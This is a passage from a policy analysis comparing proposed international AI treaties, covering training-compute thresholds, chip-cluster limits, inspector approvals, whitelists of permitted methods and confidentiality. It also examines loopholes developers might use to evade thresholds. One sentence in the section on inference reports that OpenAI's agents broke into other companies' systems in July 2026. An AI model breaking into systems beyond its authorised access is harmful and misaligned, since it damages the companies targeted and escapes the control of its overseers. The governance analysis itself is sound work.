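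The European threshold, a third of the original model's training compute, is about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Llama 3.1-405B, over a hundred times the MIRI limit. For models trained with less than 3 × 10²³ FLOP, the European threshold is the lower one. Crossing it brings paperwork and safety duties, whereas MIRI's proposal would forbid crossing its limit. The European Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently reach a third of the original compute, so a treaty that banned only those would allow nearly all post-training.

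The European rule treats a developer's changes to its own model differently, counting everything the original developer does after the main pre-training run as part of the same model. The developer must keep adding up compute for as long as the model exists and can't reset the count by releasing an update. An earlier draft, the AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* (2025), would have treated a developer's own large modifications as new models. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final texts, also notes this change.

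The MIRI draft limits each training run but does not specify when several runs count as one. Twelve runs of 9 × 10²¹ FLOP on the same model would together exceed the post-training limit, but each would be too small to need approval. By Scher and colleagues' estimate of chip speeds, sixteen H100s could complete all twelve in under three months. The treaty body could argue that twelve runs planned together are a single process. A rule that adds up all training on a model would resolve this question, but if the model's parameters were public, inspectors might not know who had already trained it.

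The wording of the limit also conflicts with its explanation. Scher and colleagues write that the limit is meant for models from before the agreement, but the article prohibits any post-training run above 10²³ FLOP. A new model might take 7 × 10²³ FLOP to pre-train and 2 × 10²³ for reinforcement learning. Its total would be below the general limit, but the reinforcement learning alone would break the rule as written. Restricting the rule to older models would fix this, but then companies could take turns adding runs of up to 10²⁴ FLOP to a new model, if inspectors approved each one. A cap on a model's cumulative training compute would avoid both problems.

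The limit also does not distinguish between training that adds abilities and training that makes a model safer. Teaching an old model to refuse requests for help with weapons counts towards the same allowance as teaching it to write better code, unless the technical body grants an exception. Casper and colleagues would exempt work that only reduces risks to society, but they would require a justification that auditors can check, because developers might pass off ordinary improvements as safety work.

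### Reinforcement learning and discarded runs

The MIRI draft lists reinforcement learning as a kind of training run, so the inference a model does to produce its attempts during this training presumably counts towards its training compute too.

A developer could avoid this by splitting the process in two. The model would first produce all its attempts, and a program would save the best in a file. The developer would then fine-tune the model on that file. If the program saved one attempt in ten, generation would take about 20 operations per parameter for each saved token, and training on that token would take only six. The MIRI draft would count only the six, missing more than three-quarters of the work. Inspectors who saw the code and data might notice, but the definition gives them no clear reason to add the missing operations.

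The European rule closes this gap for private data, at least for the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold. In the Commission's example, a developer who generates 100 samples to find the best ten must count all 100. For the lower threshold of 10²³ FLOP, which helps identify general-purpose models, only compute that contributes directly to parameter updates counts. It is unclear whether that includes the attempts in reinforcement learning. The guidelines also leave out the training of the separate reward models that score the attempts. Aguirre's rule would count that training, because a different score could have changed the finished model.

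Before a large training run, developers train many smaller models to compare designs and settings, and abandon most of them. Under the MIRI draft, each of these trials is a training run with its own compute total, but a large automated search for settings appears to count as a single run. The draft gives no rule for telling a search from a series of experiments. A hundred trials of 2 × 10²² FLOP would each need approval if they counted as separate runs, but as one search they would total 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, twice the general limit.

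Aguirre leaves out trial models that people discarded "on the basis of human judgment". If a program makes the selection instead, every trial could have affected the choice, so the causal graph implies that they should all count. A developer could avoid counting them by having an employee confirm the program's selection. The European exclusion covers exploratory research that improves a model only through lessons learnt by humans. It may not apply if an AI system runs the experiments and applies the results itself.

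Casper and colleagues would count compute spent on discarded branches, because excluding it lets a company hide much of its development work. If this count determines a model's tier, however, two identical models could belong in different tiers because one developer made more mistakes along the way. Counting failed runs makes more sense if the aim is to limit a company's total research effort. The MIRI draft tries to do that through separate restrictions on research. Casper and colleagues also accept that nobody can neatly assign basic research to a single model.

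### Number formats and repeated arithmetic

The MIRI draft counts either the actual number of operations in a training run or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher. A run of 10²⁴ 8-bit operations therefore counts as 10²⁴ FLOP. If the draft used only the 16-bit equivalent, each 8-bit operation might count as half, and a developer could do twice as many before reaching the limit. A run of 10²⁴ 32-bit operations would probably count as 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, if the draft converts operations by their length in bits, as it does when measuring chip speed.

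The Commission counts every operation equally, regardless of number format. The two rules produce the same count for numbers of 16 bits or fewer, which account for most of the arithmetic in large training runs today. Aguirre measures compute in "FLOP or other units" and does not specify a number format.

Number formats still affect how long it takes to reach a limit, because chips process shorter numbers faster. Scher and colleagues estimate that sixteen H100s would need two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, assuming 8-bit numbers and chips running at half their top speed. With 16-bit numbers and the same utilisation, they would need four years. Sixteen future chips that trained well on 4-bit numbers might need only one year to reach the same limit.

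A run's legality can also depend on whether repeated calculations count. To save memory, developers often delete intermediate results and calculate them again when needed. Doing this throughout a run adds about two operations per parameter to the usual six for each token, so a run of 8 × 10²³ FLOP by the standard formula would perform about 1.07 × 10²⁴. The MIRI draft counts the operations "done", which seems to include the repeats and would put the run over the limit. The European rule excludes them. This is fairer, because the repeats save memory without training the model further, but it means that an inspector cannot rely on the chips' activity alone.

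The Commission accepts estimates based on either the model or the hardware. For one model trained for 370,000 chip-hours on H100s, it assumes that the chips ran at 50 per cent of their top speed, which gives 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. It asks developers for estimates accurate to within 30 per cent, so a run reported as 8 × 10²³ FLOP could have used 1.04 × 10²⁴.

Such an error would matter more under a ban than under a law that only imposes safety duties. The MIRI draft calls for an estimate before the run but sets no margin of error. Casper and colleagues would require an itemised account of each activity, including the calculation, the reasons for any exemption and the basis for each estimate. For instance, a developer who bought a teacher model's answers from another company might have to use market prices to estimate the compute used to produce them.

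### Runs divided among sites

Moving part of a training run to another building does not reduce its total compute under any of the three rules. If three data centres each contribute 4 × 10²³ FLOP to training one model, the run uses 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP and exceeds the MIRI limit. The draft also restricts research into training methods that would let developers build superintelligence outside monitored facilities, or that are specifically designed to evade the thresholds.

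Separate runs are harder to classify when a developer combines their results later. Two teams could each train a copy of the same small model with 9 × 10²³ FLOP and then average the parameters, which takes very little computation. Under the MIRI draft, these would count as two legal runs, at least if both copies started untrained and the developer did no further training after averaging them. Inspectors could still stop the teams, because each run needs approval and averaging might not be on the list of permitted methods. The Commission and Aguirre would add the runs together, giving 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

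Casper and colleagues treat organisations in a formal partnership as one developer, so partners can't divide a model's training among themselves to stay below a threshold. Their rule would not cover companies that cooperate informally by publishing partly trained models for one another to train further, since each could claim the previous company's work as a free public resource. A treaty that counted all the compute used to train a model, regardless of who used it, would cover these companies if each published model came with a reliable record of its earlier training.

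## Tiers for chips and computing clusters

A developer who hides a training run will not report how much compute it uses, but still needs chips. Some drafts therefore limit hardware as well as training, so that anyone below the hardware limit would need years to finish a forbidden run. Koopmanschap and Barten list such limits for three of the eight proposals they compared: the MIRI draft, *A Narrow Path* and Aguirre's plan.

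### From speed to total compute

A short formula links the speed of a cluster to the total it can reach:

total FLOP = peak FLOP/s × utilisation × seconds

Peak FLOP/s is the combined rated speed of the chips. Utilisation is the share of that speed the run actually achieves.

The MIRI draft requires monitoring for any set of chips above 16 H100-equivalents. Sixteen H100s, at 990 trillion FLOP/s each, have a combined peak speed of about 1.58 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. At full utilisation, they would reach the draft's oversight threshold of 10²² FLOP in 7.3 days and its prohibition threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP in two years. At 40 per cent utilisation, they would take 18 days and five years respectively.

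The formula also gives the number of chips a violator would need. Reaching 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days at 40 per cent utilisation takes about 325 H100s, which would have cost roughly $10 million in 2025, and reaching 10²⁷ FLOP in the same time takes 325,000, or roughly $10 billion. A treaty with a low training cap therefore has to control much smaller clusters than one with a high cap.

### Whether the speed limits fit the training limits

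*A Narrow Path* requires a licence above 10¹⁷ FLOP/s and prohibits anything above 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. In *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of Keep the Future Human, Aguirre proposes that developers report the compute of any model above 10²⁵ FLOP in total or 10¹⁸ FLOP/s in speed. The caps would start at 10²⁷ FLOP and 10²⁰ FLOP/s.

The table shows how long a cluster exactly at each speed limit would take to reach the training threshold that goes with it.

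| Draft and duty | Speed limit (FLOP/s) | H100-equivalents | Training threshold (FLOP) | Days at full utilisation | Days at 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft, monitoring | 1.58 × 10¹⁶ | 16 | 10²² | 7.3 | 18 |
| MIRI draft, monitoring | 1.58 × 10¹⁶ | 16 | 10²⁴ | 730 | 1,827 |
| *A Narrow Path*, licence | 10¹⁷ | 101 | 10²⁵ | 1,157 | 2,894 |
| *A Narrow Path*, prohibition | 10¹⁹ | 10,100 | 10²⁷ | 1,157 | 2,894 |
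| Aguirre's plan, reporting | 10¹⁸ | 1,010 | 10²⁵ | 116 | 289 |
| Aguirre's plan, prohibition | 10²⁰ | 101,000 | 10²⁷ | 116 | 289 |

The speed limit in *A Narrow Path* reinforces its training cap and is much the stricter of the two. The largest lawful cluster, running at 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, would need more than three years to exceed the cap of 10²⁷ FLOP at full utilisation, and nearly eight at 40 per cent. In a six-month run at 40 per cent utilisation, it would perform about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a sixteenth of the cap. The training cap is a thousand times higher than the MIRI draft's, but a developer with one lawful cluster could not get near it in any ordinary project. The speed limit would also affect existing data centres, the largest of which already hold more than 100,000 H100-equivalents.

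Aguirre's speed cap does much less to slow a forbidden run. A cluster at the cap would reach 10²⁷ FLOP in less than ten months at 40 per cent utilisation. The cap also covers the running of models and does not clearly restrict the size of a training cluster, so a company with 500,000 H100s could complete such a run in about two months. The plan relies instead on permission. Under the appendixes to Keep the Future Human, hardware in a fast-connected cluster capable of 10¹⁸ FLOP/s would need regular approval to continue computing from a remote "governor", which could be the chip's manufacturer or another authority.

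The MIRI draft's limit of sixteen H100s for undeclared clusters fits its ban on training above 10²⁴ FLOP but not its oversight threshold of 10²² FLOP, which sixteen H100s can reach within weeks. Declared data centres may have any number of chips, and 100,000 H100s at 40 per cent utilisation would pass 10²⁴ FLOP in seven hours. The treaty can therefore rely on small undeclared clusters being too slow to breach the ban, but it has to monitor large declared ones.

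A speed limit also has to specify a number format. Aguirre's chapter equates 10¹⁸ FLOP/s with about 1,000 H100s or about 100 of NVIDIA's newer B200s. A B200 is ten times as fast only if it uses 4-bit numbers while the H100 uses 16-bit ones. If both use 16-bit numbers, it is between two and three times as fast. The MIRI draft avoids most of this ambiguity by multiplying a chip's speed by the length of the numbers in bits, so an H100 gets about the same score at 8 bits as at 16.

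### What makes a set of chips a covered cluster

The MIRI draft defines a "covered chip cluster" as any set of AI chips, or any networked cluster, with a combined capacity above 16 H100-equivalents. Two standard servers with eight H100s each total exactly 16, so they fall outside the definition, but adding a third server in the same building would bring all three under it.

Chips form a networked cluster if they meet any one of three tests:

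- They are in the same place.
- The connections between their separate servers add up to more than 25 gigabits per second.
- Someone has networked them to work on tasks together.

The location test applies even if the chips aren't connected, so an owner can't avoid it by unplugging the servers. The 25-gigabit test covers chips in different buildings with a fast link between them. Scher and colleagues chose 25 gigabits because it is faster than internet connections outside data centres. But the test adds up the speeds of all the links, so 26 ordinary one-gigabit office connections would exceed the limit.

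American rules once used a similar test. According to Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, President Biden's executive order required reports on single data centres with 100-gigabit networking and a capacity of 10²⁰ FLOP/s. That capacity is about 6,300 times the MIRI limit. The law firm noted that methods for training over slower connections might let developers build frontier models without triggering such rules. The third MIRI test would cover such training because it sets no minimum connection speed. Two hundred H100s in two hundred houses, for example, would form a covered cluster if their owners linked them to train one model.

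The draft's examples include NVIDIA's GB200 NVL72, which packs 72 chips into one cabinet; the CloudMatrix 384 from the Chinese company Huawei; a group of 32 of Google's TPU v6e chips; and "every supercomputer". The last example covers machines that forecast the weather or simulate nuclear weapons. Scher and colleagues see no clear line between AI chips and other advanced chips, so a state must have any machine above the limit monitored if its owner could configure it to train or run AI.

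The definition sets no limit on memory. Scher and colleagues consider memory less important than speed, although memory determines how large a model a given number of chips can hold.

### What may stay outside declared facilities

Owners may keep smaller sets of chips where they are, but may not combine or network them into a covered cluster, move them between sites to avoid monitoring, or use them for prohibited training. States may not break up a large cluster to bring the pieces below the limit. They must also make "reasonable efforts" to monitor sales of chips in case someone uses them to assemble a new cluster.

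Scher and colleagues considered registering every chip at least as fast as an H100, but decided against it. They expect few loose chips to remain once states have catalogued the clusters, and they count on whistleblowers to report new ones. This may be optimistic. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI data on 20.2 million frontier AI chips, of which 3.4 million belong to smaller known companies and unknown owners. If one in a thousand of those 3.4 million went missing, there would be 3,400 loose chips, about ten times as many as a hidden three-month training run of 10²⁴ FLOP would need.

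Owners of covered clusters keep their property, and those with large data centres accept monitoring. A company with only, say, forty H100s might have to move them to a larger site and use them remotely, as cloud customers do. The treaty body could also require further consolidation if a country spread its chips over too many sites to monitor.

### Gaming and desktop hardware

The chips in gaming computers do the same kind of arithmetic as AI chips, and some desktop cards sold for AI work are at least a third as fast as a data-centre chip. The MIRI draft defines AI chips as circuits designed primarily for AI, though the term may also include other hardware that people can effectively repurpose. The draft leaves the precise boundary to an unwritten annex.

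Whether gaming cards count matters because of the location test. If they do, and each has a third of an H100's speed, 49 of them in one room form a covered cluster. At a tenth of the speed, it takes 161. No household has that many, but a gaming café or a shop's stockroom might, since even unopened cards would count. Scher and colleagues clearly don't intend this, because they want the limit to have little effect on hobbyists and consumers. But a blanket exemption for gaming cards would let a buyer avoid the limit by filling a warehouse with them.

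Gaming cards are worse for training than their speed suggests. NVIDIA's RTX 5080 has 16 gigabytes of memory, a fifth of an H100's, so a developer has to spread a large model over many more cards. The cards then spend much of their time exchanging results over slow connections. This gives drafters some reason to exempt consumer devices.

Plan A, which the research group AI Futures Project released in 2026, leaves ordinary phones and computers alone. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes the plan as an arms control deal under which the United States and China would jointly regulate frontier AI. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, a defence of the plan's chip rules, reports the plan's estimate that training one frontier model would take 5 to 10 per cent of all the phones and computers in the world. The largest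 successful decentralised training run so far reached only about 0.1 per cent of frontier scale, and it used dedicated AI chips.

These figures are reassuring for a treaty that limits only frontier-sized runs, but less so for the MIRI draft. If a frontier model takes about 10²⁷ FLOP, 0.1 per cent of that is 10²⁴, so decentralised training has already come close to the level of the draft's ban. On the same assumption, and if the number of devices falls in proportion to the size of the run, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would need one phone or computer in every 10,000 to 20,000. That is still a huge number of machines, but a criminal who infected them with malicious software would not need their owners' consent.

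Koopmanschap and Barten exclude consumer chips from their analysis and leave open whether people could use them to break an agreement. Aguirre expects the problem to grow. He cites a finding that the cost of a given level of performance has fallen by about 30 per cent a year, which could eventually make AI chips and consumer chips overlap. At that rate, the capacity of sixteen H100s, $500,000 in 2025, would cost about $84,000 in 2030 and $14,000 in 2035. A limit that was meant to go unnoticed by ordinary people would then affect anyone with an expensive workstation.

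As a fallback under Plan A, if production of consumer hardware seemed likely to reach about twice its present level, governments could cap it and let manufacturers trade permits, or have the chips redesigned so that they could not train AI. Astral Codex Ten puts that point in the mid-2030s at current growth rates, or earlier if AI speeds up the economy. Redesign would be better for consumers if it worked. But a chip that renders games and cannot multiply matrices for a neural network may be hard to make, because modern games use neural networks too.

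### Chips that only run models

The MIRI draft's limit of 16 depends on what chips could do, regardless of how their owner uses them. A company that uses 1,000 H100s only to answer customers' questions must still keep them in a declared facility. It may run existing models there, and the draft sets no fixed limit on speed or volume.

The treaty body could, however, restrict the hardware to prevent other uses. With 2025 methods, training needs much faster connections between chips than inference does, so chips joined by slow cables can run models for customers but are of little use for large training runs. The body could also limit the chips' operations per second, memory bandwidth or number formats.

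Below the limit, nobody checks inference. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total, enough to hold DeepSeek-R1, whose 671 billion parameters take up 671 gigabytes at 8 bits each. Scher and colleagues accept this because, as of August 2025, it was not obvious that running existing models could advance superintelligence much. They warn that if models can do serious AI research or cause a catastrophe by the time a treaty is made, inspectors would have to know what the models are working on, which would be much harder than telling inference from training. OpenAI's agents were already trained when they broke into other companies' systems in July 2026, so a treaty that only stops new training would not have affected them.

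Aguirre's plan limits inference by capping the inference compute rate, which is the compute used to produce a model's next output divided by the time between outputs. For a model running steadily, this is roughly the speed of the cluster it runs on. DeepSeek-V3 uses about 7.4 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per token, so one copy generating 100 tokens a second runs at 7.4 × 10¹² FLOP/s. About 135,000 such copies would reach the reporting level of 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, and about 13.5 million would reach the cap of 10²⁰ FLOP/s.

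The cap targets systems that become dangerous by thinking very fast or by coordinating huge numbers of copies. Whether it would also apply to a popular chatbot depends on what counts as one system. Millions of copies talking to unrelated users pose a different risk from the same number working on a single project, but both could run on the same cluster at the same speed. Aguirre writes of limiting a system of "connected" networks and software, which suggests adding up only the copies that share work. A regulator would then have to trace how the copies communicate, and the measure would lose much of the simplicity that makes it attractive.

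Long-running systems could also reach the other cap, 10²⁷ FLOP, which the chapter applies to all the compute that goes into an output, including earlier inference. If each output builds on the last, a system running at 10²⁰ FLOP/s would reach that cap in 116 days, even if its training had used no compute. The plan's appendixes, however, apply the cap to training alone.

A developer can avoid the strictest liability by staying at least ten times below the caps on both training compute and inference rate. For inference, this means at most 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, or about 10,100 H100s. To claim the exemption, the developer only has to supply credible estimates of training compute and maximum inference rate.

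### Whether 16 is the right number

Scher and colleagues largely agree with the objection that nobody can police a limit of 16 chips. They think data centres with 100,000 chips are easy to find and those with 10,000 probably are too. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect anything below 100 to be quite difficult to find. They picked 16 partly because lower limits would be even less feasible.

The calculation for a 90-day run is a better defence of the limit. A hidden cluster of 17 H100s would break the rule but would need nearly five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. Inspectors must not miss clusters of a few hundred chips. Setting the legal limit about twenty times lower leaves a margin for error and means that anyone caught with 100 undeclared chips has no innocent explanation. Even so, a few hundred chips is well below the 10,000 at which Koopmanschap and Barten think detection starts to weaken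 sharply.

Scher and colleagues also suggest introducing the limit in stages. States could declare and centralise data centres above 100,000 H100-equivalents in the first 10 days, those above 10,000 in the following 30 days, and smaller ones later. These temporary hardware tiers would follow what inspectors can find. Scher and colleagues cite the precedent of the 1963 test ban, which left out underground nuclear tests because they were hard to detect. However, a government planning to cheat would have longer to hide its smaller clusters.

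Others might think 16 chips is too many. Their owner can lawfully run near-frontier models unmonitored, and could train past the oversight threshold undetected in under three weeks, although doing so without approval is illegal. Scher and colleagues reply that training on this scale probably poses minimal risk while the ban on AI research holds, and that the limit might have to drop to 8. The web version of the draft, on the If Anyone Builds It site, notes that 16 is twice the "clearly-safe limit" in the accompanying book, and calls it "likely still safe for some time yet". Halving the limit to eight H100s would double training times, to 37 days for 10²² FLOP and ten years for 10²⁴ at 40 per cent utilisation.

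A single halving would offset less than one year of better algorithms. If the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling threefold each year, the cluster size that inspectors must watch falls just as fast, from 16 H100-equivalents to about five after one year, two after two years and less than one after three. The limit would then cover ordinary desktop computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that states could monitor those, and think it would be wrong to try.

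## What must be declared, licensed or approved at each tier

Developers who stay below a draft's lowest threshold don't have to file anything. Above it, the drafts differ on what developers and governments must report and who can refuse approval. Miotti and Wasil mainly ask states to report where their large collections of chips are. Under the MIRI draft, the strictest, no training run above 10²² FLOP may start until an American and a Chinese inspector have both approved it in writing.

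Treaties bind states, so developers usually report through their governments. Under the MIRI draft, a state must report training runs to the Coalition Technical Body, even if a company or university does the training. The developer would first report to its own government. Each member would need domestic laws to make this work. Scher and colleagues point to the law Congress passed in 1998 to make American companies comply with the Chemical Weapons Convention.

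### Training runs under the MIRI draft

A state must report every run above 10²² FLOP before it starts. The report contains all the training code, all the training data and an estimate of the total FLOP. The technical body's staff may review the code and data at the training facility or through a secure system that the body has approved. Their access to the data is supervised and logged, because the data can include medical records, bank details, trade secrets and classified material. If the staff do not get enough access, the body can refuse the run.

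Inspectors from the United States and China then check the code at the facility, and those from either country can refuse the run or demand changes. This applies in every member state, so a Brazilian university planning a run of 2 × 10²² FLOP would need the consent of two foreign governments. The draft sets no deadline for their answer and does not require them to give reasons. Brazil could complain through the dispute procedure, which gives the other side 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself. The complaint would then go to the Executive Council, where either the United States or China can block a decision, so a refusal would probably stand.

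An earlier version, If Anyone Builds It's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, is easier on developers. The International Superintelligence Agency reviews the report, with no separate American or Chinese approval, and the run may go ahead if the agency does not respond within 30 days. The agency can extend this period any number of times, but states may appeal against excessive delays.

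The 30-day rule makes it harder for an agency to block a training run by not answering, but an overworked agency could let a dangerous run through by missing the deadline. The November 2025 version removes that danger but lets a government hold up a foreign competitor by not answering. The United States and China can retaliate against each other's delays, whereas other countries have no inspectors with the same power.

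The inspectors check the code against the AI Technique Whitelist, a list of permitted methods that the technical body maintains. The draft's definition of AI methods covers a model's architecture, the training algorithm, the selection and generation of data, and how a developer divides the work among chips. It excludes prompting, which does not change a model's parameters.

The Whitelist names permitted methods, unlike the schedules of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which name dangerous chemicals. Any method not on the list is illegal above 10²² FLOP, even if it is harmless. This suits a treaty meant to stop methods from improving, because inspectors don't have to judge how much better a new method is. The disadvantage for companies is that they would have to disclose a secret method to get it listed.

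The list's effect also depends on how finely it distinguishes methods. An entry as broad as "transformer" would permit thousands of designs, including some that nobody has tried, while very narrow entries would require developers to get permission for routine engineering changes. The technical body can change the list, but any member of the Executive Council can veto a change.

States must monitor research that the technical body classes as "controlled" and let the body review it. They must also set up a secure channel for people to report restricted improvements they discover by accident.

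During a run, the body may ask for checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved partway through training. If monitoring reveals "worrisome" capabilities or behaviour, the body can order a pause of that run or a whole class of runs. A state that discovers an undeclared run above the thresholds must halt and report it, and the run can resume only with the body's approval.

### One run from first report to final model

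Suppose a Canadian company wants to train a new model with 14 billion parameters on 6 trillion tokens. It owns 1,024 H100s in one building, 64 times as many as the draft allows outside a declared facility, so Canada has already registered the cluster, and inspectors monitor its use.

The company estimates that the run will use about 5 × 10²³ FLOP, half the limit for new models, so it is legal if the inspectors approve it. Canada reports the run to the technical body and provides access to the code and data.

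Specialists can read the code, but the data is too large for anyone to read in full. Six trillion tokens of English are roughly 4.5 trillion words, and one person reading 250 words a minute without a break would take about 34,000 years to finish them. The body's staff would have to rely on samples and automatic searches.

Training seldom goes exactly to plan, so the body also approves a set of small changes in advance, such as adjusting the parameters in smaller steps if the model becomes unstable. The company can make an approved change during the run as long as the body receives a report. A larger change would presumably need a new review.

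The American and Chinese inspectors visit the building. If either finds a method that is not on the Whitelist, the company must replace it or persuade the technical body to add it. Training can begin once both inspectors have signed. The run takes about two weeks, so a 30-day review would last about twice as long as the training. The company could use the chips to run existing models while it waits.

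A week into the run, the body asks for a checkpoint. At 16 bits per parameter, the model is 28 gigabytes and would fit on a memory stick, which helps explain why inspectors are not allowed to remove storage devices or data from the facility. If tests show that the model is unexpectedly good at breaking into computers and the body orders a pause, the draft sets no limit on how long the pause can last and does not specify who bears the cost.

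If the body lets the run finish, it can ask for the final model and test the model on its own premises or in a monitored data centre. The results help the body decide whether the treaty's thresholds need to change. Other governments may receive a summary, but not the model unless its owner agrees.

The articles on training and testing do not require permission to release the finished model. A company could apparently publish the parameters the day after finishing the model, even if the final tests had found something alarming. This gap is surprising because the draft is so strict about the start of training. It matters less if Scher and colleagues are right that models below the cap are not dangerous, but the draft includes pause orders in case they are wrong.

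### Registering, moving and destroying chips

Within 120 days after the agreement takes effect, each state must locate its covered clusters, move them into declared facilities and send the technical body a register. The register lists each cluster's location, the type and number of its chips, their serial numbers if available, and the connections between them. States must update it at least every 90 days.

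An appendix to the same draft has a slower timetable. Scher and colleagues expect authorities to be monitoring clusters above 1,000 H100-equivalents, which would include the Canadian company's, by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. Finding the clusters between 16 and 100 takes up to two years. Owners must report to their governments from the first day, so the clusters found late would mostly be unreported ones. Even an honest state could therefore miss the 120-day deadline, and its rivals would have to decide whether it was hiding something.

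After that, states must give 14 days' notice before anyone moves AI chips, even within one country. In the November 2025 version, the technical body must also approve the transfer, whereas the earlier version only lets inspectors watch. In an emergency, a state may move chips first and report as soon as it can. The rule has no minimum quantity, so as written it would cover the sale of a single used chip.

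The technical body would normally approve sales of chips between members and refuse sales to anyone else. Sales of chipmaking machines need the consent of the whole Executive Council, even between members. Scher and colleagues explain that chips last only a few years, but a factory can keep producing them for much longer. Without this rule, a country might join the agreement, build up a chip industry and then withdraw.

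Broken chips count as working chips until inspectors have overseen their destruction and the technical body has a certificate confirming it. Nobody may salvage or resell parts without permission. These rules stop a state from writing off a thousand chips as scrap and repairing them in secret.

Operators of declared clusters may also have to declare what their chips are computing. If the technical body cannot get enough assurance that the work is legal, the operator must switch the chips off.

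### Exemptions for medical, driving and safety work

The MIRI draft relaxes its limits for exempt training runs, but the technical body still supervises those above 10²⁴ FLOP. For smaller runs, it is unclear whether the presumption of approval also binds the American and Chinese inspectors, who must separately approve runs in writing. If it doesn't, either country could block a cancer-detection project that the technical body favours.

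Self-driving vehicles are fairly easy to exempt, because a driving system can use a lot of compute and still be unable to do much except drive. Safety evaluations need an exemption because testers may have to fine-tune a model to find out what it can do, and fine-tuning is a training run. Scholefield and colleagues include fine-tuning in the fullest access auditors can have.

Medical technology is harder to define. A network that reads X-rays is a narrow tool, but a model that answers doctors' questions needs a command of ordinary language and much of science, which makes it a general model with a medical purpose. The draft's article on research permits work on specific applications that does not advance general cognitive abilities. This could serve as a test for medical models, and it would exempt the X-ray network but probably not the doctors' assistant. The article on training does not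 include this test, so the decision is left to the Director-General and any Council member who wants to use a veto.

The earlier version requires a two-thirds Council vote for an exemption. The Council has 15 members, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, according to If Anyone Builds It. Ten countries could therefore approve a training run above the cap even if both the United States and China objected.

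Exemptions are less necessary in Aguirre's proposal because its risk tiers put few duties on narrow systems below the compute cap. Miotti and Wasil's treaty lists no exemptions from its cap, and the Conditional AI Safety Treaty rules out an exemption for an international research institute.

### Licences, registration and audits in the other drafts

The table compares the main duties. It leaves out special cases and exemptions.

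| Draft | Before or during training | Who can refuse or stop it | Before release | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft | Advance report and written approval | US and Chinese inspectors; technical body | No permission specified | Register; approval of transfers |
| *A Narrow Path* | Training licence | National regulator | Application licence for products | Compute licence |
| Aguirre's plan | Registration or an approved safety plan | Developer's national authority | Approval wherever people can use the model | Reports of total computation |
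| Miotti and Wasil's treaty | Proof of safeguards | Each state | Proof of safeguards for use | Self-reporting by states |
| Conditional AI Safety Treaty | Audits during development | AI safety institutes, with states enforcing pauses | Same audits | Reports by cloud companies |

Under a policy brief from ControlAI, the campaign group behind *A Narrow Path*, a developer seeking a training licence for a model above 10²⁵ FLOP would have to present a detailed plan for reducing risks, including a way to shut down systems that prove unacceptably dangerous. The plan would have to match the commitments made at the international AI summit in Seoul. Data centres and cloud companies with a compute licence would have to track their hardware and check who their customers are.

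Application licences cover products built on licensed models. In a brief for American lawmakers, ControlAI proposes automatically approving products that closely resemble licensed ones and add no significant capabilities. This would spare regulators from reviewing thousands of similar chatbots, but someone would have to decide whether an added capability was significant.

Because the regulator is national, an American company would not need China's consent to train a model. Companies would find this easier to accept, but foreign governments would have to trust the regulator to turn down its own country's leading firms. *A Narrow Path* calls for regulators to be independent of political decisions. That would be difficult to arrange in a one-party state, and governments elsewhere might also pressure a regulator that was holding back a leading domestic firm.

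Aguirre's Keep the Future Human also relies on national authorities. The developer's own country decides whether to allow training, but release needs approval from the authorities in every country where people can use the model, which could mean dozens for a global service. For a model in RT-3, the highest tier below the compute cap, the developer must show that it is secure, controllable, aligned with human values and resistant to malicious use. If Scher and colleagues are right that nobody knows how to align advanced AI, no developer could meet this standard, and the approval process would amount to a ban on releasing these models.

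Whoever is responsible for the hardware must report the total computation it performs, first to an American agency and later also to an international one. Eventually the chips would report directly to the international agency. The remote approval that Keep the Future Human proposes could also be metered, so that chips stop after a licensed amount of training. If the Canadian company received its 5 × 10²³ FLOP in ten equal portions, it would need a new approval about every 34 hours. A regulator could then end the run remotely by withholding the next approval.

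The reporting duties in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* are much vaguer. States must report the amount and location of "large concentrations of advanced hardware" to "relevant international authorities". The treaty doesn't define "large", name the authorities or specify how often states must report. It defines advanced hardware as chips that can build a system above 10²¹ FLOP. One H100 can do that in about a month, so nearly any modern AI chip would qualify, and what states must report depends almost entirely on the meaning of "large".

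Each state writes its own safeguard rules for developers. The treaty's examples include outside audits, information security, estimates of the probability of harm and predictions of dangerous capabilities. States must also regularly test whether they can stop a training run before or immediately after it crosses the cap. These tests are useful because a pause order achieves little if nobody knows how to carry it out.

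Under the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, developers do not appear to need permission to start training. AI safety institutes or other public bodies examine the model during development, at intervals the institutes approve and with at least partial access to its inner workings. Accredited private firms can audit the developer's security and management. Cloud companies report how much compute each customer uses, which helps authorities spot anyone who has crossed the threshold without disclosing it.

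Secrecy makes this system harder to run across borders. Scholefield and colleagues report that an institute may be able to do the most sensitive tests only on models from its own country. The institutes would then have to accept one another's results, so American officials might have to trust a Chinese report on a Chinese model. China had no official national institute when Scholefield and colleagues wrote, although five organisations together did similar work.

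### Who may see the declarations

A training declaration contains much of the information a company would most want to keep from its competitors. In the earlier version of the MIRI draft, the agency keeps this information confidential unless it finds that a run violates the treaty. It then gives all members enough information to judge for themselves, according to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies. The November 2025 version requires the technical body to share information about declared runs with the US and Chinese governments. Another article requires the body to share everything it receives or produces, including registers and inspection results, and forbids it to withhold anything from either government.

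Confidentiality gives developers less reason to hide their work. It also limits the damage if the agreement collapses, because two governments that held the code from every declared run would start the next AI race with everyone else's methods. Scher and colleagues note that IAEA staff face criminal penalties for leaks, and that the agency has benefited from intelligence shared by its members. They also list leaks of sensitive information among the risks of their agreement.

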